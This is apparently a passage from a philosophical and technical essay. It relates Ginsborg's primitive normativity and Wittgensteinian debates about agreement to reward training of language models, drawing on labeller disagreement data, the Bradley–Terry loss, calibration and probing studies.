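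Ginsborg first describes what the parrot and the child have in common. Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "green" using objects that are all green, opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will then say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. The training explains why it says "green" and not some other word. But the training is consistent with several ways of using the word afterwards, and the parrot's nature explains why it responds to the colour rather than the other two features. She thinks a child's responses have the same two causes.

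A child might learn to count by twos just by listening to other people do it. She says "2, 4, 6" and continues with "8", and someone asks her whether she should have said "7". She may be unable to explain that she is adding two, and may not even understand the question "What is 6 plus 2?" But she can still be surprised by the suggestion and insist that 8 comes next, or that it fits what she said before. For Ginsborg, she takes "8" to be appropriate in a primitive sense that does not depend on first recognising a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of "ought" primitive normativity.

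The example can be described in two other ways. The child may only have a habit, accompanied by pleasant feelings about adult approval, or she may already grasp the rule "add two" without being able to put it into words. Ginsborg argues that both descriptions make it hard to see how counting could teach her the rule. If she had to grasp the rule before she could count by twos, she could not have learned it by practising counting. If she only had a habit, strengthening it would bring her no nearer to the rule, unless grasping the rule is nothing more than having the habit. A sense that certain numbers belong together would give practice something to build on. Ginsborg admits that this argument does not conclusively rule out either alternative. She prefers her own view mainly because it helps to answer a sceptical puzzle about meaning that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein.

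In Ginsborg's account, someone grasps the rule "add two" if she can reliably count by twos and takes each step to be appropriate as she makes it. This also makes sense of mistakes. A person who forgets to carry and gives 115 as the sum of 68 and 57 has failed to do what she was disposed to regard as appropriate. Nobody would say that a grain of salt did something wrong by failing to dissolve, because it has only failed to show its usual disposition. Ginsborg has argued elsewhere that speakers use words with understanding only if they regard their own use of them as appropriate, which the parrot presumably does not.

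On this account, the child's training and natural tendencies explain why she says "8", just as the parrot's explain its answers. Her sense that "8" is appropriate does not explain her answer, because "8" strikes her as the right continuation only as a result of that training and those tendencies. So even a philosopher who thinks that the parrot misses something essential can agree that reinforcement produces correct answers about colour without that sense of appropriateness.

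### Critics of primitive normativity

Ginsborg rejects the suggestion that the child is following the rule "do the same as before". She argues that children have to learn the word "same" from examples, like any other word. To learn it, a child must already be able to recognise that a new use fits the earlier ones, so this recognition cannot depend on the concept of sameness. She also borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a person continuing the series 1, 3, 5, 7 knows what comes next even though he is unsure whether he is doing the same thing each time or something different.

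Adrian Haddock turns this reasoning against Ginsborg. In *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'* (2011), he questions whether her account escapes the sceptical regress that Kripke described. The worry Ginsborg takes from Haddock concerns the word "correct". If a child has to learn that word from examples too, she must recognise new uses of it as correct before she has the concept, so the account seems to need what it was supposed to explain.

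Ginsborg answers that children do not learn "correct" in the way they learn "red" or "same". A teacher who says "That's right" also uses a tone of voice or a gesture that encourages the child to go on, and "No!" discourages her. The child does not have to learn what these natural signs mean, any more than she has to learn which way to look when someone points. This stops the regress, but it assumes that the child has some capacity before she is taught. Ginsborg said in 2011 that her account presupposes a capacity to entertain "a concept of normative fit", and that she was not trying to reduce this to anything simpler.

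On Ginsborg's view, a child can be corrected without already knowing what counts as right in counting or in naming colours. But she must already be able to take things as right or fitting at all, and reinforcement does not give her this ability. Ginsborg rejects the prior grasp of particular rules that Sellars's regress seemed to demand, but she still requires a very general prior grasp of "ought". Her view does not explain how any creature could acquire that ability, which is a weakness if the aim was to show how understanding develops out of training.

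Another difficulty arises when two learners disagree and neither can appeal to a rule. Suppose a second child continues 2, 4, 6 with "9", just as confidently as the first child answered. Ginsborg denies that the two have an equal claim to be right, because our own sense that the first child is right outweighs the theoretical thought that they do. An online encyclopedia listed 637 number sequences that contain 2, 4, 6, 8, and one of them continues with 30, 32, 126 and 128, which are the neighbours of certain prime numbers. Ginsborg says that even a brilliant child who continued in this way would owe us an explanation, while a child who said "10" would not. This reasonably describes how people treat one another, but it helps less with a learner whose natural tendencies are unlike ours, as a network's may be, because it appeals to reactions the learner might not share.

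Thornton argues that Ginsborg has to choose between two versions of her view. Ginsborg writes that the child may have no conception of what one step has in common with another, but also that the child insists the next number fits. Thornton objects that if the child really has no conception of what she is doing, there is nothing she is trying to do and might fail at. Her behaviour would merely accord with a rule that an observer can state, as the parrot's does. Thornton prefers to say that the child has a local conception, which she can show by examples but cannot state in general terms. It may cover only some cases, so a child who sorts bright green toys with confidence might not know what to do with very dark green or with green light.

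Local conceptions give Thornton a reply to Fodor. A child can test whether other people's word "green" matches something she has already grasped in this limited way, so she does not need the full concept to learn the word. Thornton accepts that the reply is only partial, because a local conception is still a conception and he does not claim to explain how the first one could develop from tendencies that involve no concepts. He therefore credits the child with more at the start of learning than Ginsborg does.

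*Wittgenstein on Going On* appeared a year before Thornton's paper, but it contains material for a reply to it. Ginsborg quotes a passage in which someone suggests that a pupil who cannot state a rule must grasp it intuitively. Wittgenstein asks why the pupil must grasp the rule, and not simply how he ought to go on now. On this reading, the child knows only how she ought to take the next step. Whether that counts as a conception may be partly a matter of terminology. But Thornton's demand that the learner be able to fail by her own lights is substantive, and Ginsborg accepts it too, since she defines a mistake by what the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate.

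Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, separates this sense of "ought" more sharply from truth. She argues that when Kripke calls meaning normative, he means that it justifies a speaker's claim to be going on as she ought from earlier uses, not her claim to be saying something true. The distinction is also useful for reward training, because a policy might continue a pattern of rewarded answers perfectly and still produce a false answer if the people who rewarded the earlier ones were wrong.

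### Who is the trainer?

In the presidential case, the trainer in Sellars's sense is the person who preferred the Bush answer. She had a rule in mind, something like "prefer the answer that names the right president", and acted on it. When a program checks answers against a key, the trainer is whoever wrote the key. A reward model does the reinforcing, but it does not follow a rule about which answers to reinforce. It is itself a trainee that passes on what it learned from the labels. It is more like Sellars's clock, because it ought to give better answers higher scores, and its developers are responsible for making sure that it does.

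This arrangement satisfies Sellars's requirement that someone have the rule, but the person who has it is further from the learner than a parent is from a child. A parent can notice that a child has picked up the wrong pattern. Under Sellars's definition, the pattern also depends on which responses the trainer actually reinforced, whatever rule she had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues instructed their labellers about accuracy, but the pattern that governed the policy's summaries was copying.

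It is much less clear whether anything in a network corresponds to taking a response to be appropriate. The probability that the policy gives to an answer does not correspond to this, because it measures only how strongly the policy tends to produce that answer, and the parrot has strong tendencies too. A reward model's score looks more like an evaluation, but it comes from a network that did not produce the answer, whereas Ginsborg's child takes her own next step to be appropriate. The score that direct preference optimisation recovers concerns the policy's own outputs, but it measures only how training has changed the policy's tendency to produce them.

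A researcher might look inside the network for a representation of the rule. Ginsborg considers a similar proposal about the child. She grants that the child's brain might contain a representation of "add two", and that reinforcement might even work by building one. But the child has no access to it, so it could not be her reason for taking "8" to be appropriate. Such a representation would be internal information about correctness, but not normative understanding.

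A model's statements about its own answers are also weaker evidence than a child's would be. When Ginsborg's child insists that 8 comes next but cannot explain addition, she is unlikely to be repeating an argument she has heard, and she seems to have the attitude before she has the words for it. A language model learns the words first. It can object to a wrong answer and state the rule that the answer breaks, but its pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the same, so it could have learned the objection in the same way as it learned the answer.

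### A code that nobody taught

Agents that have never been trained on text avoid this problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks to cooperate in a ten-step game. Each agent has a private number from 0 to 2, which it sees only at the start, and a second number called its context. At every step it chooses two actions, one that depends on its own private number and one that depends on its partner's. The right choice for the second action is the remainder when the sum of its partner's private number, its own context and the step number is divided by 3. If these are 2, 4 and 3, the sum is 9 and the right action is 0. An agent cannot see its partner's number, but at each step the partners can send each other one of six tokens or stay silent. The tokens have no meaning when training starts.

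The agents developed codes that worked. Without messages, they correctly chose the action that depends on the partner's number 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With messages, they were correct 91 per cent of the time. Each of the ten training runs produced a different code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different runs, messages barely helped on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made performance worse because the receiver took a token to stand for the wrong number.

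These results suggest that reward alone can produce rule-governed communication without a prior rule for what the tokens mean. Nobody decided which token should stand for which number, so Sellars's bees are a better comparison than his parents and children. But the researchers did have a rule for the actions, because they wrote the formula that determined which ones earned a reward. They also introduced the parts of the task in four planned phases. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that human knowledge shaped the environment, the agents and the reward, so they call the agents' exposure to human language minimal rather than zero.

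Calling the agents' behaviour "rule-governed" also goes beyond the evidence. A table with three rows is enough to record which token goes with which number, and Wu and Xiao do not claim that their agents do more than look things up. When the agents met contexts not seen in training, their messages still depended mainly on their private numbers, so the code carried over, but their actions were hardly better than chance. The test was harsh because each new context arrived through an input that had never been active, so an agent could not tell which number it represented. The test gives no sign that the agents had learned the arithmetic as a rule, but they might have failed it even if they had. Sellars's term "pattern-governed behaviour" describes what the agents did without assuming more than the evidence shows.

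Another part of the experiment comes closer to Ginsborg's idea of a mistake. Each agent received an echo of its last message, and a quarter of the time the experimenters replaced the token with a random one. Speaking carried a small penalty, so agents usually stayed silent once they had sent their number. After a scrambled echo, they spoke more often, by about 12 percentage points on average, with an increase in all ten runs. Wu and Xiao could read the token an agent had chosen from its internal state with perfect accuracy, but could read the token that actually went out only 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that the agent compares the echo with what it meant to send. The increase disappeared in a control condition where the echo came from a different round and carried no information about the agent's own message.

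Wu and Xiao contrast their agents with a thermostat, whose target temperature comes from a person. Each agent's target is a token that it chose itself, using a code that the agents developed in training. An agent can therefore make something like a slip of the tongue, where what comes out differs from what it selected, and can then correct it. But the agent compares the echo with the token it selected. If it selected the wrong token for its number and the message went out intact, the two would match and nothing would prompt a correction. The child who insists on "8" is judging whether the number fits what came before, not whether she said the number she had chosen.

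In a variation on the game that tests something nearer to this, the experimenters sometimes changed an agent's private number after it had sent a message, making the old message wrong. On a clear channel, the agent became about 52 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. When the experimenters also scrambled the echo, the agents that Wu and Xiao could test nearly always sent the token for the new number instead of repeating the old one. Reward is enough to explain this, because an agent earns more when its partner has the right number. But that explanation doesn't rule out that the agents have a sense of what is right, since Ginsborg also explains the child's choice of "8" by training and natural tendencies. She credits the child with something more because the child is surprised at being told to say "7", and because counting plays a part in the child's later grasp of the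 rule.

The agents were also more likely to correct a message when the correction would help their partner more. After a scrambled message at step 1, their rate of speaking rose by 36 percentage points, and a correction improved the partner's accuracy by 25 points. By step 3 the partner usually had the number already, a correction improved accuracy by about 1 point, and the rise in speaking was below 3 points. People also let a slip pass when the listener has understood them, but they can still recognise that they said the wrong thing. Wu and Xiao's measurements cannot show whether the agents recognise errors or have only learned when sending a token again increases their reward.

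## Does learning from people's verdicts require the idea of agreement?

A preference label records one person's verdict, and developers usually pool verdicts from many people. If those people never agreed, a reward model could learn nothing useful from them. This might suggest that the learner needs the idea of agreement, even if it doesn't need to know beforehand which answers are right. Perhaps a verdict can teach only a learner who takes it as one that others would share.

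A pupil can learn from a teacher's agreement without already having the idea of agreement. In §208 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher guides a pupil partly by expressions of agreement. The pupil only has to respond to a nod by carrying on, without knowing that it expresses agreement. Wittgenstein can seem to support the opposite view in §224, where he calls the words "agreement" and "rule" cousins and adds that a pupil who learns to use one learns to use the other with it. He connects "rule" with "same" in a similar way in §225. But a pupil who learns two words together does not have to know either of them first.

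### Agreement in the background

In §241 an imagined critic accuses Wittgenstein of holding that human agreement decides what is true. He replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. In §242 he adds that people who communicate must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions, and he compares this to measurement.

Suppose several people measure a table with the same tape and get 90 centimetres, three metres and 12 centimetres. If their results kept varying this much however careful they were, nobody would call it measuring. Measurement therefore depends on results usually matching. But agreement doesn't determine the table's length, which stays the same even if everyone misreads the tape. Similarly, the question of who was president in 2006 has an answer partly because people use "president" and the names of years in the same way.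 Given that usage, the answer is Bush, even if every labeller prefers the answer "Clinton".

So teaching can depend on agreement without the pupil already having the idea of agreement. In *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm (1989) quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein makes this distinction. People could not use colour words if they did not mostly call the same things red, but "the concept of agreement does not enter into the language-game", Wittgenstein's term for an activity that involves using words. Malcolm gives the example of a sign at a busy London junction. Unless nearly all drivers read it the same way, there would be chaos and the sign would be useless. Yet each driver just looks at the sign and turns, without asking other motorists for their opinions.

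The same is true of a child who learns from two parents. If one encouraged her to say "8" after "6" and the other encouraged "9", their corrections would conflict. Because the parents agree, their corrections reinforce each other, whether or not she has noticed that they agree.

Learners often agree without consulting anyone. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, quotes a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein points to a coat and says that tailors now call its colour "Boo". The word could have thousands of meanings, but listeners with the usual training would all fetch something of the same colour. Their agreement results from their training and their similar reactions, so they cannot have needed to understand it before the training began.

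### Could someone follow a rule alone?

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement rules and language require. Malcolm holds that rules can exist only in a community whose members act alike. In *Malcolm on Language and Rules* (1990), Baker and Hacker accept that people must agree in their judgments to share a language, but think someone could have a language that nobody else shared.

The difficult case is a person who has been alone since birth, unlike Robinson Crusoe, who grew up among other people and took his English and arithmetic with him to the island. Malcolm thinks someone alone since birth could no more follow a rule than carry on a trade. He quotes the opposing view from an earlier book by Baker and Hacker, who say a practice must be sharable but need not be shared. On their view, it is enough that other people could learn what the solitary person does and tell when she does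 it correctly.

Their main argument concerns the relation between a rule and the acts that accord with it. Someone who is adding two and writes anything but 1002 after 1000 has made a mistake, whatever her neighbours write. If majority behaviour were the test of correctness, a community could make 1004 correct just by writing it. Malcolm agrees that the next number is 1002, but denies that the words "add two" are enough to determine this. He cites Wittgenstein's example of people who multiply thousand-digit numbers and get different results however often they check. Wittgenstein says that they are no longer calculating. On this view, there would be no such thing as the right result without agreement, though agreement does not make any particular result right.

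Malcolm also argues that following a rule has to differ from thinking that one is following it. He thinks this difference can't exist for someone who has always been alone, because her signs have no use apart from what she does with them. But she might cut a notch for each day, count the notches twice and discover that she skipped one the first time. If he replied that her second count is only more of her own behaviour, the same objection would apply to a community that checks its own results, since nobody outside it corrects them. Other people's checks are more independent than her own, but that looks like a difference of degree.

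Neither side requires a learner to start with the idea of agreement. For Malcolm, the agreement that matters is that people act and react alike, not that they hold the same opinion. He quotes Wittgenstein's example of a chimpanzee that scratches a figure in the earth and another that scratches a row of them. Wittgenstein says that this alone would not be a case of giving and following a rule. But if one chimpanzee had taught the other through imitation, reward and punishment, and the trained animal then continued figures it had never seen before, Wittgenstein would say that one wrote down rules and the other followed them. Malcolm uses the example to show that rules need a social setting, but it also describes training by reward, and the trained chimpanzee needs no idea of agreement at the start.

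### How disagreement becomes a sign of error

People do eventually treat disagreement as a reason to think someone has made a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, tries to explain how this could have started. He imagines creatures like us who do not yet follow rules, and considers what they could do with each of three human abilities.

The simplest case is sensitisation. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors will also peck at those of other colours. It responds to triangles, but it cannot think about triangularity or try to judge correctly whether a door is triangular.

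The creatures can also act together. To hunt as a group, they need to pay attention to a kind of animal, which they might call a "tigroo". But if two of them disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may just give up the hunt. Each uses the word whenever her own reactions prompt her to, so she cannot be wrong by her own standard.

A teacher and a pupil assume that there is one kind of animal, the tigroo, for both of them to recognise. When they disagree, they conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, perhaps because of distance or poor eyesight. They can ask other people and will usually defer to the majority. Pettit holds that the majority's view is normally evidence about whether the animal is a tigroo and does not make it one. He makes an exception for arbitrary conventions, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, where the majority cannot be wrong.

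This gives agreement a more active role than it has for the drivers at the junction, because the creatures do sometimes consult one another. But they could already respond to tigroos before they consulted anyone, and the new habit grows out of their teaching. Pettit adds that they need not think about whether they share a target, as long as they act as if they do. He also allows that an individual might notice variation in her own reactions, find out what was interfering with them and correct for it, although he thinks this is unlikely. On his account, we came to have standards that we can fail to meet by interacting with other people, though it is not strictly impossible for someone to develop such a standard alone.

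Of these three abilities, the pigeon's is most like a reward model's. If one labeller prefers the Bush answer and another prefers the Clinton answer, reward training uses both labels, and the scores settle somewhere between them. Two people who noticed the same disagreement might instead look up the answer.

### What a split vote does to the scores

Suppose that many people compare outputs A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. Let d be A's score minus B's. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

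average loss = −p log(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigmoid(d)).

The slope of this loss as d changes is sigmoid(d) − p. While the predicted probability is below p, increasing the gap lowers the loss, and once the probability is above p, increasing the gap raises it. The loss is therefore lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, which gives

best gap = log(p/(1 − p)).

If 75 per cent of people prefer A, the best gap is log 3, or about 1.10. At that gap, each label for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.25 and each label for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.75. There are three times as many labels for A, so the pushes cancel. The best gap is about 2.20 if 90 per cent prefer A and 4.60 if 99 per cent do. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best gap and something else has to stop the growth, such as the end of training.

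If people split evenly on every pair, the best reward model would give all the outputs for a prompt the same score, and the policy would have nothing to learn from it. The labels must therefore contain some agreement for the reward model to learn which outputs people prefer. But the network does not need to count the labellers, compare their verdicts or have the concept of a majority. Its prediction approaches the share of people who prefer one output to the other because the training updates from opposing verdicts balance at that value.

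The formula also explains why one person's labels are enough to train a reward model, since a labeller who always preferred A would produce the same labels as a thousand people who all preferred it. A 75 per cent share could likewise mean that three people in four always prefer A, or that everyone prefers A three times in four, and the loss is the same in both cases. The formula needs regularity in the labels, and Baker and Hacker also emphasise regular behaviour over many occasions in Wittgenstein's account of rules. Malcolm could still reply that a single labeller learned to judge answers in the community where she grew up.

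### How often labellers agree

People who label responses often disagree, although how often depends on how researchers measure disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. In one of them, MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose the response they preferred or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. They disagreed about which response was better on about 39 per cent of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

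HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses, and three to five people rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred each person's preference from the difference between that person's two ratings, and found disagreement on 24 per cent of pairs. They had to include examples that the published dataset omits because the labellers disagreed too much, so the published version alone understates the disagreement.

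A rate of agreement means little unless we know how often people would agree by chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed in 39 per cent of cases, exactly two agreed in 53 per cent, and all three differed in 8 per cent. If they had guessed, all three would have agreed in only 6 per cent of cases. These figures imply that two annotators picked at random agreed in about 57 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

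Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that gives more weight to larger disagreements.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every verdict is the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when language models should apply a user's stated preferences, one annotator approved all 200 pairs of test items and the other approved 199. They agreed on 99.5 per cent of the pairs, but their kappa was zero, because a person who approved everything without looking would have matched the second annotator just as often. On the harder task of selecting every acceptable reply to a request, the two annotators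 chose exactly the same set in 62 per cent of 400 situations.

Agreement can also be high among judges who make the same mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80 per cent of 300 sampled pairs, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent. The models' higher agreement does not show that they judged more accurately than the humans.

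People do not always agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms. It counts a pair as a conflict when the scores differ by at least 15 points. The typical PRISM annotator had conflicts on more than half of these pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on about a third. Some of the conflicts may be reasonable, since similar prompts sometimes deserve different scores. But if many are not, even a single labeller's scores may lack the regularity that a reward model needs.

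### Why labellers differ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity. Noise includes mistakes that checking the facts can correct, as when a labeller prefers a fluent answer that is false. Preferences are ambiguous when people want different things from an output. For example, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, and more careful checking would not remove that disagreement.

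Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they studied came from differences in what people wanted, not from errors. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 examples in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then classified 50 new examples from each, and an example could have several causes. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 per cent. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labellers disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's virtues and the other imitated its command line. The researchers did not entirely agree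 on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for each dataset.

Pettit's account helps explain why this matters. If two labellers disagree about a sum, at least one of them is wrong, because they are trying to judge the same thing. If they disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be, they may be judging different things, and then neither has to be wrong. Part of understanding agreement is knowing which disagreements are a reason to look for a mistake. The Bradley–Terry loss treats all disagreements alike, so a three-to-one split gives a best-fitting reward gap of 1.10 whether the minority is bad at arithmetic or has different tastes.

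### One score for a divided population

Developers often reduce several labels to the majority's choice before training. This turns a three-to-one split into a unanimous verdict, so the best gap grows from 1.10 to infinity. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority verdicts and others on every individual label. Training on every label made the predictions less extreme. On MultiPref pairs where labellers agreed, these models gave the response they favoured an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the models trained on majority verdicts. But both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly when labellers disagreed as when they agreed.

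Training on every label may not solve the problem. The formula for the best gap assumes that training can set the gap for each pair separately, but a real network has to predict from the text of a new pair whether people would disagree about it. A few labels on each training pair may not teach it to do so.

Even when a reward model represents a split in people's preferences exactly, the policy trained on it can almost never give the minority the answer it prefers. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce A and B, and three-quarters of people prefer A. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best policy's odds of producing A are 3^(1/β) to 1. If β is 1, the policy produces A 75 per cent of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. If β is 0.5, it produces A 90 per cent of the time, and if β is 0.1, the odds are about 59,000 to 1.

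A single score per output also loses information about why a vote was close. A gap of zero may mean that nobody cares which output they get, or that half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. With three outputs, the scores can fail to reflect even clear majorities. Suppose a third of people rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Matching each majority requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, but A cannot score above B, B above C and C above A at the same time. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair.

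### Scores that represent disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. Suppose that the gap between the scores a person gives A and B varies across people in a bell curve centred on zero, and that a person calls the pair a tie if her gap is less than 1 in either direction. If the standard deviation is 0.2, almost everyone calls it a tie. If it is 3, only about 26 per cent do, while about 37 per cent prefer A and 37 per cent prefer B. The average gap is zero in both cases, but the spread shows whether people are indifferent or divided.

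Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the individual labels, then compared how well these and ordinary reward models could tell divided pairs from agreed ones. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The distributional models scored 0.16 higher than the ordinary ones.

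A group-specific reward model receives information about who is judging, so it can score the same output differently for each group. If half of the labellers always want short answers and the other half always want long ones, a single score for each answer does not help predict a labeller's choice, but a model given the labeller's group can predict every choice. However, developers must first decide which groups to distinguish, and people within a group may still disagree with one another or with themselves.

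Some philosophers who apply Wittgenstein to AI recommend something similar. They point out that people interpret instructions alike partly because they share a culture, social groups and habits of mind. They propose that trainers show a system how different people carry out the same instruction in different situations, or tell it only whether its own attempt was satisfactory. The system would then connect these examples and verdicts with the backgrounds of the people involved. This reflects the idea that agreement depends on shared training. But a satisfied trainer can be wrong about a fact, and recording her background does not correct her mistake. The proposal is more promising for requests like the one about the necklace, where the answer depends on who is asking, than for the question about the president.

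A model that predicts disagreement accurately on new pairs has internal information about agreement, but it is less clear that it has an idea of agreement. The spread is one more number the network outputs, which developers might use to make a policy ask what the user meant, or might ignore. A large spread could also mean either that people have different tastes or that some have made a mistake.

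A system would come closer to having the idea of agreement if it used predicted disagreement as Pettit's creatures use actual disagreement. It would look for a mistake when people disagreed about a sum, and stop looking when it found that they wanted different things. Since Pettit does not require his creatures to reflect on what they are doing, a machine might acquire this habit through training too. It would then have learned a great deal from people's verdicts before learning to treat disagreement as a sign of error, the same order in which his creatures learn.

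## What do pretrained models already carry about correctness before any reward?

Pretrained language models support the common account, that the learner understands correctness before reward, much better than the untrained networks that learned backflips do. They have learned to predict text in which teachers mark homework, forum users correct one another and reviewers point out mistakes. Suppose a passage quotes a pupil who says Bill Clinton was president in 2006, and then gives the teacher's reply. A model that gives "No" a high probability after "Clinton" and a low one after "Bush" will predict such passages better than a model that ignores the difference. So pretraining alone can teach a model to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

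Pretraining can also teach a model to produce incorrect answers, because the text it learns from includes people's mistakes. A model with plenty of information about who was president may still answer "Clinton" when continuing text in which a pupil would wrongly give that name. Its answers therefore may not show all it has learned, so researchers also examine its probabilities and internal states.

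### Calibrated answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 70 per cent probability are correct 70 per cent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests calibration on the meaning of an answer, counting "Bush" and "It was George W. Bush" as the same answer. Nearly all the pretrained models it studied were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether briefly or in a full sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well.

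The pretraining loss helps to explain this. If 80 per cent of the passages that raise a certain question give the same answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model trained on a split vote. But pretraining matches the model's probabilities to what people write, and these match the truth only as far as people write true things. If most passages repeat a popular myth, the model that predicts them best will give the myth a high probability.

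A model can be calibrated and still have no information about which of its answers are correct. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 500 right. The first gives every answer with 50 per cent confidence. The second gives half its answers with 80 per cent confidence and the other half with 20 per cent, and gets 80 per cent and 20 per cent of them right, respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence helps separate its correct answers from its mistakes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* presents its results as reliability diagrams, which group answers by confidence and plot the accuracy of each group. The first model would appear as a single point, and the second would show accuracy rising with confidence.

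Reward can damage calibration. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model's best guess is right 70 per cent of the time and its second guess is right the other 30 per cent. It will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it gives the two guesses in those proportions, and 70 per cent if it always gives its best guess. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes it towards always giving its best guess, with 100 per cent confidence but only 70 per cent accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that later stages of training can make models overconfident.

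Kadavath and colleagues linked training on human preferences to poor calibration in 2022. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the pretrained model Llama 2 with its chat version, which was further trained on human preferences. The pretrained model was well calibrated on each wording of a question, and combining its answers across paraphrases brought little improvement. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording. How often a model gives an answer can therefore be a better guide to that answer's correctness before reward training than after it.

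A pretrained model's confidence is not always a reliable guide to correctness. Pretrained models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but the same models became poorly calibrated and systematically underconfident when they wrote out their working first.

A researcher can also ask a model directly whether an answer is correct. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) describes a method that shows a model a question and an answer, adds "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as a score. This score can differ from the probability that the model would give that answer itself. A model might often produce a pupil's mistake but still give "Yes" a low probability when asked about it, because its training text includes writing by both pupils and teachers. If "Yes" is consistently more probable after correct answers, the model distinguishes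 them from incorrect ones. But the score is still a next-token prediction, and it shows only how the model continues a text that ends with that question.

### Reading correctness from internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a probe on Huginn-3.5B, a language model that updates its internal state 32 times by default before producing an answer. No reward signal in the model's training had marked some of these states as better than others. Each run starts from random noise, so the same question can lead to different answers.

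Du and colleagues sampled 100 runs for each problem in two sets, one of school arithmetic and one of Python programming. They compared runs that led to correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. The correct runs tended to converge on similar paths, while the incorrect ones were more scattered. To measure the difference, they trained a classifier on five runs per training problem to predict from the model's internal states whether the answer would be correct.

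The classifier ranked a correct run above an incorrect one nearly always on new arithmetic problems and about 80% of the time on new programming problems. Its rankings improved when it was given more of the 32 states, up to a point. It also transferred to other kinds of problems, which makes it less likely that it relied on a chance correlation within one dataset.

Part of the score could still come from recognising easy problems. A classifier that rated every run on an easy problem highly would rank many correct runs above incorrect ones, even if it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same problem. The within-problem comparison suggests this is not the whole explanation, but that comparison was visual.

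Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe is a separate network that researchers train on answers they have already marked correct or incorrect, so it can learn to combine the model's activations in a way that nothing in the model does. Du and colleagues allow that these internal states may have no "intrinsic notion" of correctness, and they define a correct state as one that leads to a correct answer.

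To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether its behaviour changed. Du and colleagues instead used the classifier to choose among runs, which made Huginn's answers more accurate. This improvement suggests that the model was not making full use of information in its own states. If a score of 0.8 held among runs on a single problem, a classifier choosing between one right and one wrong program would pick the right one 80 per cent of the time.

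A reward model resembles a probe because its scoring layer also takes a pretrained network's activations as input, although training usually changes the rest of the network too. If correctness is easy to decode from those activations, the reward model has much less to learn from the labels, which supports the empirical claim that information already in the network helps reward training. The network does not have to use that information before reward training, because training can connect it to the score.

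### "Freedom" and "Love"

Pretraining also gives models leanings on questions that have no correct answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models. Six started from versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and four from Gemma, Google's family.

The study grew out of an odd result in earlier work by some of the same researchers. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

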